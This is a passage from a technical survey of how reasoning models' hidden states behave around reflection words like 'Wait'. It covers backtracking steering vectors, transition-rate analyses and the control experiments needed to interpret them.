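| "Wait" | 40 | 40 | 95 | 60 |
| "So" or "Now" | 40 | 40 | 90 | 58 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The speed more than doubles at both "Wait" and the control words. Only 5 of the 55 units in the jump are specific to "Wait". Researchers should average within each trace before averaging across traces, so that a trace with 50 reflections doesn't dominate the result.

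Researchers can also define the event as the start of a sentence that a person or language model has labelled as backtracking, rather than as a particular word. If the labels are good, this includes backtracking without a "Wait" and leaves out any "Wait" that changes nothing. Word lists are cruder. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts phrases including "actually", "instead of" and "rather than", and warns that the total is a surface measure, not a count of real revisions.

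Reflections also come in clusters, so the tokens before one event may belong to the aftermath of another. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, had Qwen3-8B score the backtracking in 6,000 of its own traces on 60 AIME problems. They grouped backtracks into a burst if each started within 500 words of the one before. At moderate thresholds on the 2024 problems, 92 to 93% of backtracks in wrong traces had at least one other backtrack in the same burst, compared with 70 to 73% in correct traces. Researchers who kept only isolated events would draw more heavily on correct traces. But a window of 20 tokens on each side needs a much smaller gap than 500 words, so they could still keep many clustered events.

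### Why the states before the word are better evidence

A jump in speed at "Wait" may reflect only the word itself, since speed partly measures how different two neighbouring tokens are. Control words such as "So" and "Now" don't fully solve this, because their vectors differ from that of "Wait". If the vector for "Wait" is further from that of a full stop than theirs are, the path will move faster at every "Wait", including those that don't mark a change in the reasoning.

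A reflection or backtracking word can't affect the hidden states before it, so it doesn't influence speed up to position −1, just before the word. A turning angle also uses the next step, so the last unaffected angle is at −2. A change in these unaffected measurements is better evidence that a shift began before the word appeared.

Even so, the earlier states can show only that a reflection has become more likely. Zhuang and colleagues' regeneration test showed that the text before a reflection seldom determines whether one will occur. Researchers can therefore stop a trace just before "Wait", continue it once with "Wait" and once with "So", and compare the two paths. The paths are identical up to position −1, so any difference must come from the word and the text that follows it.

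Middle layers are more informative here than the final layer. The final-layer state at −1 determines the probability of "Wait", so states that lead to "Wait" will almost inevitably differ at that layer from states that don't. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) decoded the states at successive layers into words as "Wait" emerged, using a 7B DeepSeek-R1 model and a 4B Qwen3 model. Words such as "but", "however", "so" and "therefore" ranked high in the middle layers, while reflection words became dominant only in the late layers. This suggests that the models represent some general turn in the text before they represent the particular word.

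### TRACED's transition analysis

None of the main studies combines all these controls. *Beyond Scalars* comes closest to measuring path geometry at such moments, in TRACED's eight-direction coordinates. It assigns every token to a reflection, exploration or certainty state and measures how the path changes as the model moves between states.

The average change in curvature was largest when the model went from exploration to reflection (about 0.042), compared with about 0.031 from certainty to reflection. The average change in displacement was largest from exploration to certainty (about 0.076), compared with about 0.050 when the model stayed in certainty. These values depend on TRACED's coordinates and scale, so only their order is informative. *Beyond Scalars* interprets sharp turns as an effect of hesitation and large displacements as progress.

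Correct and incorrect traces also had different transition rates. The transition rate from state A to state B is the chance that the next token has state B, given that the current token has state A.

| From | To | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Certainty | 0.16 | below 0.05 |
| Reflection | Certainty | 0.13 | below 0.05 |
| Exploration | Reflection | 0.25 | 0.37 |
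| Certainty | Certainty | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Certainty | Reflection | about 0.25 | 0.51 |

*Beyond Scalars* concludes that incorrect reasoning gets stuck in "hesitation loops", while correct reasoning maintains certainty long enough to consolidate its thoughts. The rates don't support this description, because the average stay in certainty is too short to consolidate anything in either case. If the chance of staying in certainty is 0.37, as in correct traces, the average stay is 1/(1 − 0.37), or about 1.6 tokens. In incorrect traces it is about 1.2 tokens.

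The rates mostly show that certainty is rarer in incorrect traces. A trace must enter a state about as often as it leaves, so certainty covers roughly 17 to 20% of tokens in correct traces and less than 6% in incorrect ones.

The labels come from three word lists. Reflection includes "wait" and "recheck", exploration includes "but" and "alternatively", and certainty includes "therefore" but also "first", "then" and "next". TRACED computes vocabulary scores from each final-layer state and labels the token according to which list contains the highest-scoring word. There is no "none of these" label, so even a digit in the middle of a sum gets one of the three. The label depends on what the model might write next, so the state just before "Wait" can already count as reflection.

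These labels are tied to the geometry, because TRACED computes both from the same final-layer states and the same output matrix, $W_U$. Suppose the best exploration word leads the best reflection word by 2 points at one token and trails it by 2 points at the next. The difference between some two words' scores must then have changed by at least 4 points, so the step's length in TRACED's weighted space must be at least 4/√2, or about 2.8. A change of label therefore guarantees some movement in the full space, before TRACED reduces it to eight directions.

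This overlap can't explain every result. The path also moved a lot when the label stayed at certainty, and the overlap doesn't by itself determine which transition should turn most sharply. But the analysis still needs a comparison with meaningless labels. Researchers could build three lists of unrelated words, such as colours, animals and tools, and check whether moving between them produces equally large changes. They could also have readers label the text without access to the hidden states.

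Two other studies measure movement along the path directly, though not around "Wait". *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measures the change between adjacent tokens at each layer, and compares correct with incorrect traces layer by layer and step by step. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* examines what follows once a trace has reached its conclusion. It divides each sentence's forward progress by its total displacement and finds weaker progress in the continuation an editor removed than in the reasoning the editor kept. Many sentences in both groups barely moved, so the study advises against using the measure to delete individual sentences.

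### What the states before "Wait" contain

The remaining evidence concerns the content of the states, not the speed or curvature of the path. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared the state at the token just before "wait" with the state at an identical token, such as a full stop, with no reflection in the next 100 tokens. Matching the tokens rules out the current token as the source of any difference. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the pretrained model it came from, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 500 competition mathematics problems.

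In both models, the two kinds of state formed separate groups in a two-dimensional plot of layer 15 of 28. The pretrained model reflected in only 0.6% of its own responses, but it reflected 18.6% of the time when the researchers gave it the reasoning model's text up to a reflection. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the ability to reflect exists before reasoning training.

The rise to 18.6% is good evidence for that conclusion. The plot is weaker evidence, because the pretrained model was given text that another model had written. Text leading up to a "wait" may contain a strange result or an unfinished argument, which the hidden states of any competent model would reflect. The comparison also doesn't control for position in the solution. A stretch of 100 tokens without a reflection may be a routine calculation or the final write-up, so the separation in the plot could partly come from comparing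 different stages of a solution.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on layer 15 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. A crosscoder is a network that rewrites the states of two models as combinations of shared features. For each feature, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would change if they set the feature to zero at the preceding token. They then studied the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

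The features that made "wait" more likely were mostly active on "wait" and "But" in passages of backtracking. Many seemed to do little besides promote the word, since amplifying them often produced repetition such as "WaitWait...". The features that made "wait" less likely were more varied. Some were active when the model was finishing its reasoning. Amplifying others made the model return to its original approach, express uncertainty or recall unrelated facts. These features were also more often specific to the reasoning model, which suggests that during training the model learned when not to write "wait" as well as when to write it.

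So the state before "Wait" carries information about several possible continuations. But Troitskii and colleagues chose the features by their effect on one word, so the first group's link to that word is unsurprising. The examples of changed behaviour all come from one prompt, which asked for three primes that add up to 100.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) measured hidden states along one direction over time. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which a model tries to guess a hidden rule, and computed the direction by subtracting the average state before a successful edit from the average state after it. In Qwen3-8B, a state's cosine similarity with this direction correlated with whether the model would say its answer was correct. On AIME problems, the similarity fell sharply just before a backtracking phrase. Traces with backtracking also had lower similarity than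 traces without it when compared at the same distance from the start to control for length.

This is the most direct evidence of a change that begins before the reflection word. But it covers only position along a single direction, so it doesn't show whether the path as a whole moves farther or faster than usual. The main text also doesn't compare the fall with what happens before words such as "So" or "Now". If the value dips at the end of every sentence, a dip before "Wait" is little evidence of doubt.

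### Two roles of "wait"

A model may write "wait" while it is still looking for an answer or after it has found one. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, separated these cases by cutting each trace at successive points, making the model answer immediately, and recording the probability it gave to the correct answer's digits. In traces that reached the correct answer, this probability usually rose suddenly.

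They located the jump by comparing the average of the four measurements before each point with the average of the four after it, and choosing the point with the largest increase. If the four values before a point are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and the four after it are 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1, the increase is 0.95 − 0.15, or 0.80. A "wait" before the jump is a "rethink", which often extends or revises the reasoning, and one after the jump is a "recall", which usually checks an answer the model already has.

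Event-aligned measurements should average rethink waits and recall waits separately, because if the path speeds up at one and slows down equally at the other, the changes cancel in a combined average. However, the procedure for finding the largest increase always returns one, even in a noisy series without a real jump, and it can be applied only after the trace is complete and the correct answer is known.

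Hwang and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, trained on about 1,000. s1.1 used about 1.5 times as many rethink waits, but a rethink wait in R1-Distill was about four times as likely as one in s1.1 to come before a rise of more than 80% in the answer's probability. The same word can therefore relate differently to progress in two models of the same size and family. Because its training set was small, s1.1 may have learned to write "wait" better than it learned when to write it.

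"Wait" was also more likely in incorrect traces, where R1-Distill gave it an average probability of 25.8% after a paragraph break, compared with 15.4% in correct traces. TRACED derives its reflection label from the scores of such words, so its transition rates may partly measure this difference in wording.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether reflections coincide with changes in a model's expected answer. They studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion weights and GPT-OSS with 120 billion, on multiple-choice questions. They used a probe to predict the model's final choice from the combined states of all the tokens so far. Another language model marked backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in the text.

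These events occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially, but results were inconsistent on whether the two coincided. A hard question may produce both, with neither causing the other. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, which is another reason not to expect the hidden state at "Wait" alone to reveal a change of answer.

### Do reflection words mark real changes of course?

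d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in more than a million traces. They first filtered for verbal cues, then had GPT-4o judge whether the model had really changed its approach. Only about 6.3% of traces contained such a shift. Most traces came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, saved at 20 points during reinforcement learning.

For that model, accuracy was 2.6% in traces with a shift and 16.4% in traces without one. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved. The separate results are more useful. The last column compares attempts at the same problem and adjusts for the randomness of sampling.

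| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% | +3.3 points (not significant) |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −8.3 points |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0 points |

In mathematics, comparing attempts at the same problem removes more than half of the raw gap, but shifted attempts still do worse. The shifts may not be the cause, because a model may change course when its attempt is already failing and would have failed anyway. The results for larger models are less complete, and the paper gives conflicting shift rates for DeepSeek-R1, at most 0.25% in the text and 4.96% in a table.

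d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also triggered reconsideration themselves. After a first attempt, they ran the model again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. Reconsideration can therefore help even if spontaneous shifts are a bad sign, although a second attempt also gives the model more computation, which may account for some of the gain.

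Suppressing reflection and backtracking words tests whether a model needs them. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025), Wang, Feng and colleagues set the scores of words such as "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but" and "check" so low that the model would practically never choose them. The table gives results on the 2025 AIME.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with words suppressed | Normal length (tokens) | Length with words suppressed (tokens) |
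|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% | 68.0% | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 59.3% | 62.7% | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7% | 64.4% | 14,987 | 12,930 |

Accuracy hardly changed. With 30 problems and five runs, QwQ's gain of 1.3 points amounts to two more correct answers out of 150. In one example, Qwen3-32B still rejected a false solution and checked its result without using any of the banned words. A model can therefore reflect without the usual words, and an analysis that aligns traces only at "Wait" would miss such reflection.

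Models trained to imitate another model's traces depended more on the words. Smaller Qwen3 models trained this way lost more than 12 points on the same competition. Hwang and colleagues found a smaller loss in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which fell from 81.0% to 77.3% across three benchmarks when they suppressed the words most associated with wrong answers. Those words included "Wait" and "Alternatively" but also "In" and "If", so the loss may not come from reflection alone.

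Timing also matters, since an early backtrack is compatible with a correct answer but repeated late ones usually accompany a wrong one. In the AIME traces that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi studied, the first moderate backtrack came earlier in correct traces than in wrong ones, after about 2,000 words rather than 3,000 on the 2024 problems. In the last twentieth of a trace, 4 to 5% of segments contained a moderate backtrack if the trace was correct, compared with 21 to 25% if it was wrong. These averages pool easy and hard questions, so difficulty may account for part of the difference.

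Defining backtracking by changes in the model's answer would avoid the dependence on wording. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason without writing text. It counted a backtrack when one answer led for at least three consecutive steps and a different answer later led for at least three and became the final one. These reversals occurred in 32% of cases and were associated with 34% higher accuracy, the opposite of the pattern for verbal shifts in mathematics. In models that write their reasoning, researchers could find similar reversals by asking for an early answer at regular intervals. They could then measure the path's speed and turning around each reversal, whether or not the model wrote "Wait".

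## Finding and testing directions tied to reasoning behaviours

Researchers can study a behaviour such as backtracking without measuring the whole path, by looking for one direction in hidden-state space along which the model's states differ when the behaviour occurs. They can then plot a path's position along this behaviour direction, or shift the path along it and see whether the text changes.

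### The procedure

Most studies use a method called difference of means:

1. Generate traces and label the places where the behaviour occurs.
2. At one layer, average the hidden states at those places to get $\mu_+$.
3. Average the hidden states from other places to get $\mu_-$.
4. Subtract to get the vector $d = \mu_+ - \mu_-$.
5. Repeat this at other layers and choose the layer where the vector has the most effect.
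6. On new problems, add $\alpha d$ to the hidden states as the model writes. A positive $\alpha$ should make the behaviour more common, and a negative one should make it rarer.

The push is the same wherever the path happens to be, unlike in steering towards a reference path.

Suppose a model has two-dimensional hidden states. Two states recorded at backtracks are (3,5) and (5,5), and two recorded elsewhere are (0,1) and (2,1). The averages are (4,5) and (1,1), so their difference $d$ is (3,4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the unit vector $\hat{d}$ = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of a state $h$ is the dot product $h \cdot \hat{d}$, which measures how far along the direction the state lies.

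| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | (1,1) | (2,1) | (3,4) | (4,6) | (2,2) |
| Projection | 1.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

Projecting the path onto $d$ gives a curve over time that peaks at token 4. For comparison, the average projection is 6.4 for backtracking states and 1.4 for other states. Researchers can check whether such a curve changes before a backtrack, as Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey did with their value direction. The curve leaves out all movement at right angles to $d$. For example, a step from (1,1) to (5,−2) has length 5 but leaves the projection at 1.4.

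Steering changes the projection directly. Adding half of $d$ to (1,1) gives (2.5, 3) and raises the projection from 1.4 to 3.9, halfway between the two averages.

### Vectors for four behaviours

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, applied this method to models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They read 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, and defined six behaviours: restating the task, deduction, adding knowledge, testing examples, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. They then used GPT-4o to label the text.

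On 100 tasks, five reasoning models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for five baselines. The reasoning models also devoted a larger share of their sentences to backtracking, uncertainty and testing examples. Deduction and restating the task were about equally common in both groups, so the steering experiments covered only the other four behaviours.

Venhoff and colleagues computed the vectors from three reasoning models' traces on 500 tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote across ten categories. The models were Qwen versions with 1.5 and 14 billion weights and a Llama version with 8 billion. The researchers limited each response to 1,000 tokens, so behaviours that mostly appear late in a long trace had little influence on the vectors.

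For each behaviour, they averaged the states over the labelled text and the token just before it, using up to ten tokens. They subtracted the average over all traces, including those with the behaviour. If every state counts equally and a fraction $p$ of them show the behaviour, this shortens the vector without turning it:

$$\mu_+ - \mu_{\text{all}} = (1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

The shortening doesn't matter because they rescaled every vector to the length of the layer's average hidden state. A bigger concern is that the first average covers only traces that contain the behaviour. If lateral-thinking puzzles provoke more backtracking than probability questions, the vector will partly reflect the difference between the two kinds of task.

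To choose a layer, they estimated how much the next-token probabilities would change if they added the vector just before the behaviour. Running the model again for every layer and place would be slow, so they used a linear approximation,

$$\Delta L \approx d^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial h},$$

where $L$ measures the change in the output. The paper gives KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, as the quantity for $L$. Taken literally, the formula would then give zero everywhere, because the divergence from the original output is at its minimum when nothing has changed. The actual calculation must have differed in some way from this description.

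The estimated effects peaked in the middle layers. Venhoff and colleagues also ruled out early layers where the vectors closely resembled the embeddings of particular tokens. They chose layer 12 of 32 for the Llama model, layers 15 to 18 of 28 for the smaller Qwen model and layers 24 to 29 of 48 for the larger one.

They then steered the models on 50 unseen tasks. Adding a vector increased the share of text labelled as backtracking, uncertainty or testing examples, and subtracting it reduced that share. The paper shows the sizes of these changes only in a chart, without exact numbers. In one printed example, the larger Qwen model works out the chance of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. It recalls the size of the deck and the number of hearts with or without steering, but with the adding-knowledge vector it also lists the four suits and notes that each has 13 cards.

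The experiment shows that the vectors change the text, but it establishes little about reasoning. The averages include the opening words of each behaviour, such as "Wait", and GPT-4o both labelled the original traces and scored the steered ones. A vector that only made the model write "Wait" more often could therefore pass the test. The study reports no comparison with random vectors and no accuracy after steering.

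Venhoff and colleagues also found that most pairs of vectors had low cosine similarity, except for a moderate similarity between uncertainty and backtracking. They take the low similarities as evidence of distinct mechanisms. But every vector is a deviation from the same overall average, so the deviations must roughly cancel. If six equally common behaviours covered all the text and had vectors of equal length, the average similarity between pairs would be −0.2 whether or not the mechanisms were distinct. The moderate positive similarity between uncertainty and backtracking is therefore more informative than the low similarities.

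### A direction from the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked whether a backtracking direction exists before reasoning training. They had R1-Distill-Llama-8B write traces for 300 prompts and GPT-4o label the backtracking sentences. They ran the traces through both R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a vector from each model's states.

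They took the states from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the previous sentence. Vectors from this window steered better than vectors from the backtrack itself, and averaging over the window leaves out the "Wait" that opens the backtrack. At layer 10, where steering worked best, the vectors from the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees.

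Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model's states made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. The reasoning model's own vector had about as strong an effect. Neither vector had this effect on the base model.

Ward and colleagues compared the base model's vector with the average hidden state, random noise, a scaled-up copy of the current state, and vectors for deduction and restating the task. All of these had weaker effects, but random noise still noticeably increased the use of "Wait", apparently without making the text incoherent. Some of the backtracking caused by steering may therefore be a general response to disturbed hidden states.

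### Does the vector merely promote "Wait"?

Ward and colleagues tested whether the vector works simply by raising the score of "Wait" in the output. They multiplied the vector by the output matrix $W_U$ to get vocabulary scores, then averaged the scores of all tokens containing "wait" or "but". The base model's layer-10 vector did not raise these scores significantly. Vectors from later layers did raise them, but were less effective for steering.

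This rules out a direct boost to the words but not an indirect one, since the 22 layers after layer 10 could turn the vector into a higher score for "Wait" without changing the reasoning. The main measure of success was also a count of "wait" and "hmm". The researchers compared sentences containing "wait" with GPT-4o's backtracking labels at several steering strengths.

| Steering strength | "Wait" sentences labelled as backtracking | Backtracking sentences containing "wait" |
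|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 48.1% | 68.0% |
| 12 | 47.7% | 62.9% |

Under strong steering, GPT-4o labelled fewer than half of the "wait" sentences as backtracking. The researchers themselves judged about 83% of the sentences found by keyword to be real backtracking, and noticed that GPT-4o sometimes labelled such sentences as uncertainty instead. The vector probably induces backtracking, but the keyword count exaggerates the effect at high strengths.

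The same vector is a poor detector of backtracking. In unsteered traces, the projection onto it was positive across much of the text, including places where no backtracking followed, and some backtracking occurred without a positive projection. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

### What training adds

Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training repurposed something the base model already represented. For example, the base model might represent that an argument looks doubtful, and training might teach it to backtrack when it does. This explanation fits the results for one pair of models, but the finding that the base model could not be steered relies on counting "wait" and "hmm". Zhu and colleagues found that a pretrained model reflecting unprompted used other words, such as "Reconsider", which this count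 would miss.

Zhu and colleagues also had more success steering pretrained models. They built their vector by comparing the token before "wait" with identical tokens elsewhere. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 44.8% to 56.8% and its average response length from 1,294 to 2,671 tokens. They don't report how often the steered model reflected in this test, so the gain may come from longer reasoning of any kind.

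Their intervention was also different. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they changed each state to

$$h + \alpha\, d\,(h \cdot d),$$

which amplifies whatever component the state already has along $d$. A state with a negative projection moves further from the reflective side even when $\alpha$ is positive.

A broader test suggests that the answer depends on the type of training. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had a base model generate text while a reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, they used the reasoning model's hidden states to select one of 5 to 15 behaviours, then steered the base model with a vector for that behaviour. They trained these vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's outputs instead of computing them as differences of means.

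Steering closed part of the accuracy gap between each base model and its reasoning counterpart. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1% alone and 81.8% with steering, while the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 95.8%, so steering recovered 20.7 of the 34.7 points, or 60%. On average, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for four pairs in which the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, and 11% for four pairs in which it was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

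The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while imitation also teaches it new ones. Ward and colleagues' pair of models is one of the imitation pairs, and steering recovered almost nothing for that pair (between −5.5% and 1.2%, depending on the benchmark). This agrees with Ward and colleagues' failure to induce backtracking in the base model, and with Gjølbye and colleagues' earlier attempt to transfer behaviour directions to a baseline, which had no consistent effect.

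The researchers acknowledge that low recovery could also mean the training procedure found poor vectors for the imitation pairs. The 76% doesn't mean that the base models could reason this well on their own, because a reasoning model chose when to intervene and which behaviour to induce.

### Correcting reasoning from another source

*Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (Chang, Lee and Wu, 2025) studStudies how models correct mistakes in reasoning supplied to them. The researchers gave two small models problems with flawed reasoning, followed by an added word or symbol. In one problem, a man drives 180 miles from home and then 135 miles back. The supplied reasoning has both distances right but ends with the wrong conclusion that he is still 180 miles from home. The model repeats 180 when the added word is "Answer", but subtracts and gets 45 when it is "Wait".

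| Level of reflection | Added text | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | "Wait", "Alternatively", "Check" | 36–47% | 54–68% |
| Intrinsic | An end-of-text marker, "#", "%" | 28–33% | 25–43% |
| None | "Answer", "Result", "Output" | 4–7% | 8–21% |

Chang and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the added text for each level of reflection, then subtracted one level's average from another's to get a vector. Adding such a vector once, at one layer and one token, generally raised accuracy, but by less than writing a trigger word did. Using the vectors to suppress reflection had a larger effect, and the researchers conclude that reflection is easier to suppress than to induce.

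That asymmetry is weak evidence about reflection. Almost any vector large enough to disrupt a model will lower its accuracy, while very few will raise it, so suppression should look easier even if the vector has no special link to reflection. The vectors also contain the difference between the words "Wait" and "Answer", because the researchers recorded one set of states at each word. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by comparing identical tokens.

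The levels may also differ mainly in whether the model continues working. "Answer" prompts an immediate result, so the model has no chance to find the error. When Chang and colleagues used the vectors to search for new trigger words, "Then" was among the top five for Qwen and gave 46% accuracy, versus 36% for "Wait", although "Then" doesn't suggest reconsideration. "Oops" gave Gemma 70%, more than any of the original triggers.

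When researchers supply the reasoning, they know where the error is and can measure whether the model corrects it. But this method can't show how a model comes to doubt reasoning it wrote itself, which is what the backtracking vectors are meant to capture.

### Controls

The basic control is a set of random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, computed directions between deductive, inductive and abductive questions in Qwen3-14B. On their measure of accuracy recovery, steering with these directions scored 40.0%, and 20 random directions averaged 31.7%. If $k$ of $N$ random directions do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value is

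$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}.$$

Here $p$ was 0.286, so five of the 20 random directions matched or beat the chosen one. With 20 directions, $p$ cannot fall below 1/21, or 0.048, so a convincing result would need more random directions. The vectors in the later study by Venhoff and colleagues passed a similar test easily. In two pairs of models, the full method recovered about 77% of the accuracy gap, while random vectors of equal length gave −28% and −13%.

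Researchers also need to check that the steered model still writes coherently, because counting "wait" in incoherent text would be meaningless. When Sahoo and colleagues added two vectors at once, the output became incoherent every time, whether they had chosen the vectors or drawn them at random.

Accuracy can be misleading if the output limit is short. Zhuang and colleagues steered R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B away from reflection and raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.8% to 78.4%, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. But Zhu and colleagues got 84.1% from the same model on the same problems without steering, in responses that averaged 4,755 tokens. Much of the gain from steering probably came from more responses finishing before the cutoff. Researchers should therefore report accuracy under a generous limit, along with the share of responses that never reached an answer.

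Steering can also change behaviours other than the intended one. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, a "confidence" vector reduced reflection steps on the 2025 AIME from 90.53 to 33.77 and backtracking steps from 35.50 to 5.93. A study that counted only backtracking might have called it a backtracking vector. Scoring every labelled behaviour after steering with every vector would show how specific each vector is. *ReflCtrl* (2025) adds its reflection direction only at the start of each reasoning step and reports shorter traces with little loss of accuracy.

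Finally, labels may reflect wording or format instead of behaviour. Sahoo and colleagues took each type of question from a different dataset, and a probe identified the type with 100% accuracy from the state at the end of the prompt. When they removed information about the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the probe detected only format, but type and dataset were the same variable in this design, so removing information about one also removed information about the other. The probe's perfect score was therefore uninformative, and the experiment leaves open whether the states also held information about the type of reasoning.

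Better labels can improve a vector. Zhuang and colleagues regenerated the text ten times from each of 541 points where the model had reflected or changed its approach, and kept the 36 points where the behaviour recurred at least eight times. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 49.6% with the vector built from these points, compared with 42.6% using all 541 points and an average of 42.5% using random sets of 36. They chose the threshold of eight using the same 500 problems on which they measured accuracy, so the true gain may be smaller.

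### Decoding, inducing and using

Evidence for one of the following claims doesn't establish the others.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Researchers can decode the behaviour | The projection predicts it in new traces, at matched positions and tokens |
| The vector can induce the behaviour | Adding it has more effect than adding random vectors, and the text stays fluent |
| The model normally uses the vector | Natural changes along it come before the behaviour, and removing them prevents it |

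Steering with Sahoo and colleagues' directions works no better than steering with random ones, even though their directions separate the labels perfectly. Ward and colleagues' vector induces backtracking but is poor at detecting it.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on the second and third claims in three larger models. These models often propose an answer, backtrack, and propose the same answer again. About 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times on average.

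The researchers computed two directions. For the confidence direction, they interrupted the model after each proposal, had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and subtracted the average low-confidence state from the average high-confidence one. For the commitment direction, they subtracted the average state at earlier proposals from the average at final ones. The table shows the difference between subtracting and adding each direction, first in the probability that the next word is a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But", then in the model's stated confidence.

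| Model | Backtracking, confidence vector | Backtracking, commitment vector | Stated confidence, confidence vector | Stated confidence, commitment vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

Both vectors control backtracking about equally well but are nearly perpendicular, so there isn't a single "backtracking direction". Their cosine similarity averages 0.028 in the layers around the confidence vector's best layer.

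Two dissimilar vectors can each cause backtracking even if backtracking depends on only one direction. Suppose a model backtracks whenever the two coordinates of its hidden state sum to more than 5, and its current state is (1,2). Adding either (3,0) or (0,3) raises the sum to 6 and causes a backtrack. These vectors are perpendicular, but both work by raising the same sum. Low similarity between vectors is therefore poor evidence of separate mechanisms, including in the first study by Venhoff and colleagues.

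The last two columns are better evidence that more than one component is involved. The commitment vector changes backtracking but has much less effect on stated confidence, so the two vectors must affect later processing differently. Ward and colleagues also observed that some backtracks occur without their direction, which suggests several components.

Models seem to differ in whether they normally use the confidence direction. In unsteered traces, the projection onto this direction correlated with committing to the answer in Olmo (rank correlation 0.49) and Qwen3 (0.64), but not in R1-Distill (0), even though steering R1-Distill with the same vector worked well. The projection also correlated with the probability of a backtracking word in all three models. Cheng and colleagues warn that successful steering doesn't guarantee that models use the direction to the same extent without steering.

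Subtracting a vector is not a clean test of normal use, because it can push states outside their usual range. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting $d$ from (1,1) gives a projection of −3.6, lower than any in the original data. If backtracking then stops, the unusual state may be the reason. A better test replaces each state's projection with its ordinary average $m$ and leaves everything else unchanged:

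$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{d} - m)\,\hat{d}.$$

With $m$ = 1.4, the state (4,6) becomes (0.52, 1.36). If backtracking becomes rarer after this change, and equally large changes along random directions have no such effect, the model probably relies on the direction to backtrack. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since a model with several ways to backtrack could lose one and still use the others.

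## Testing whether whole-path measures separate correct from failed traces

Three studies reduce each hidden-state path to one or two numbers and use them to predict whether the model's final answer is correct. The predictions usually do better than chance, with AUROCs mostly between 0.6 and 0.85. But a measure could score this well by tracking trace length or problem difficulty rather than the quality of the reasoning.

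### Net, cumulative and aligned change

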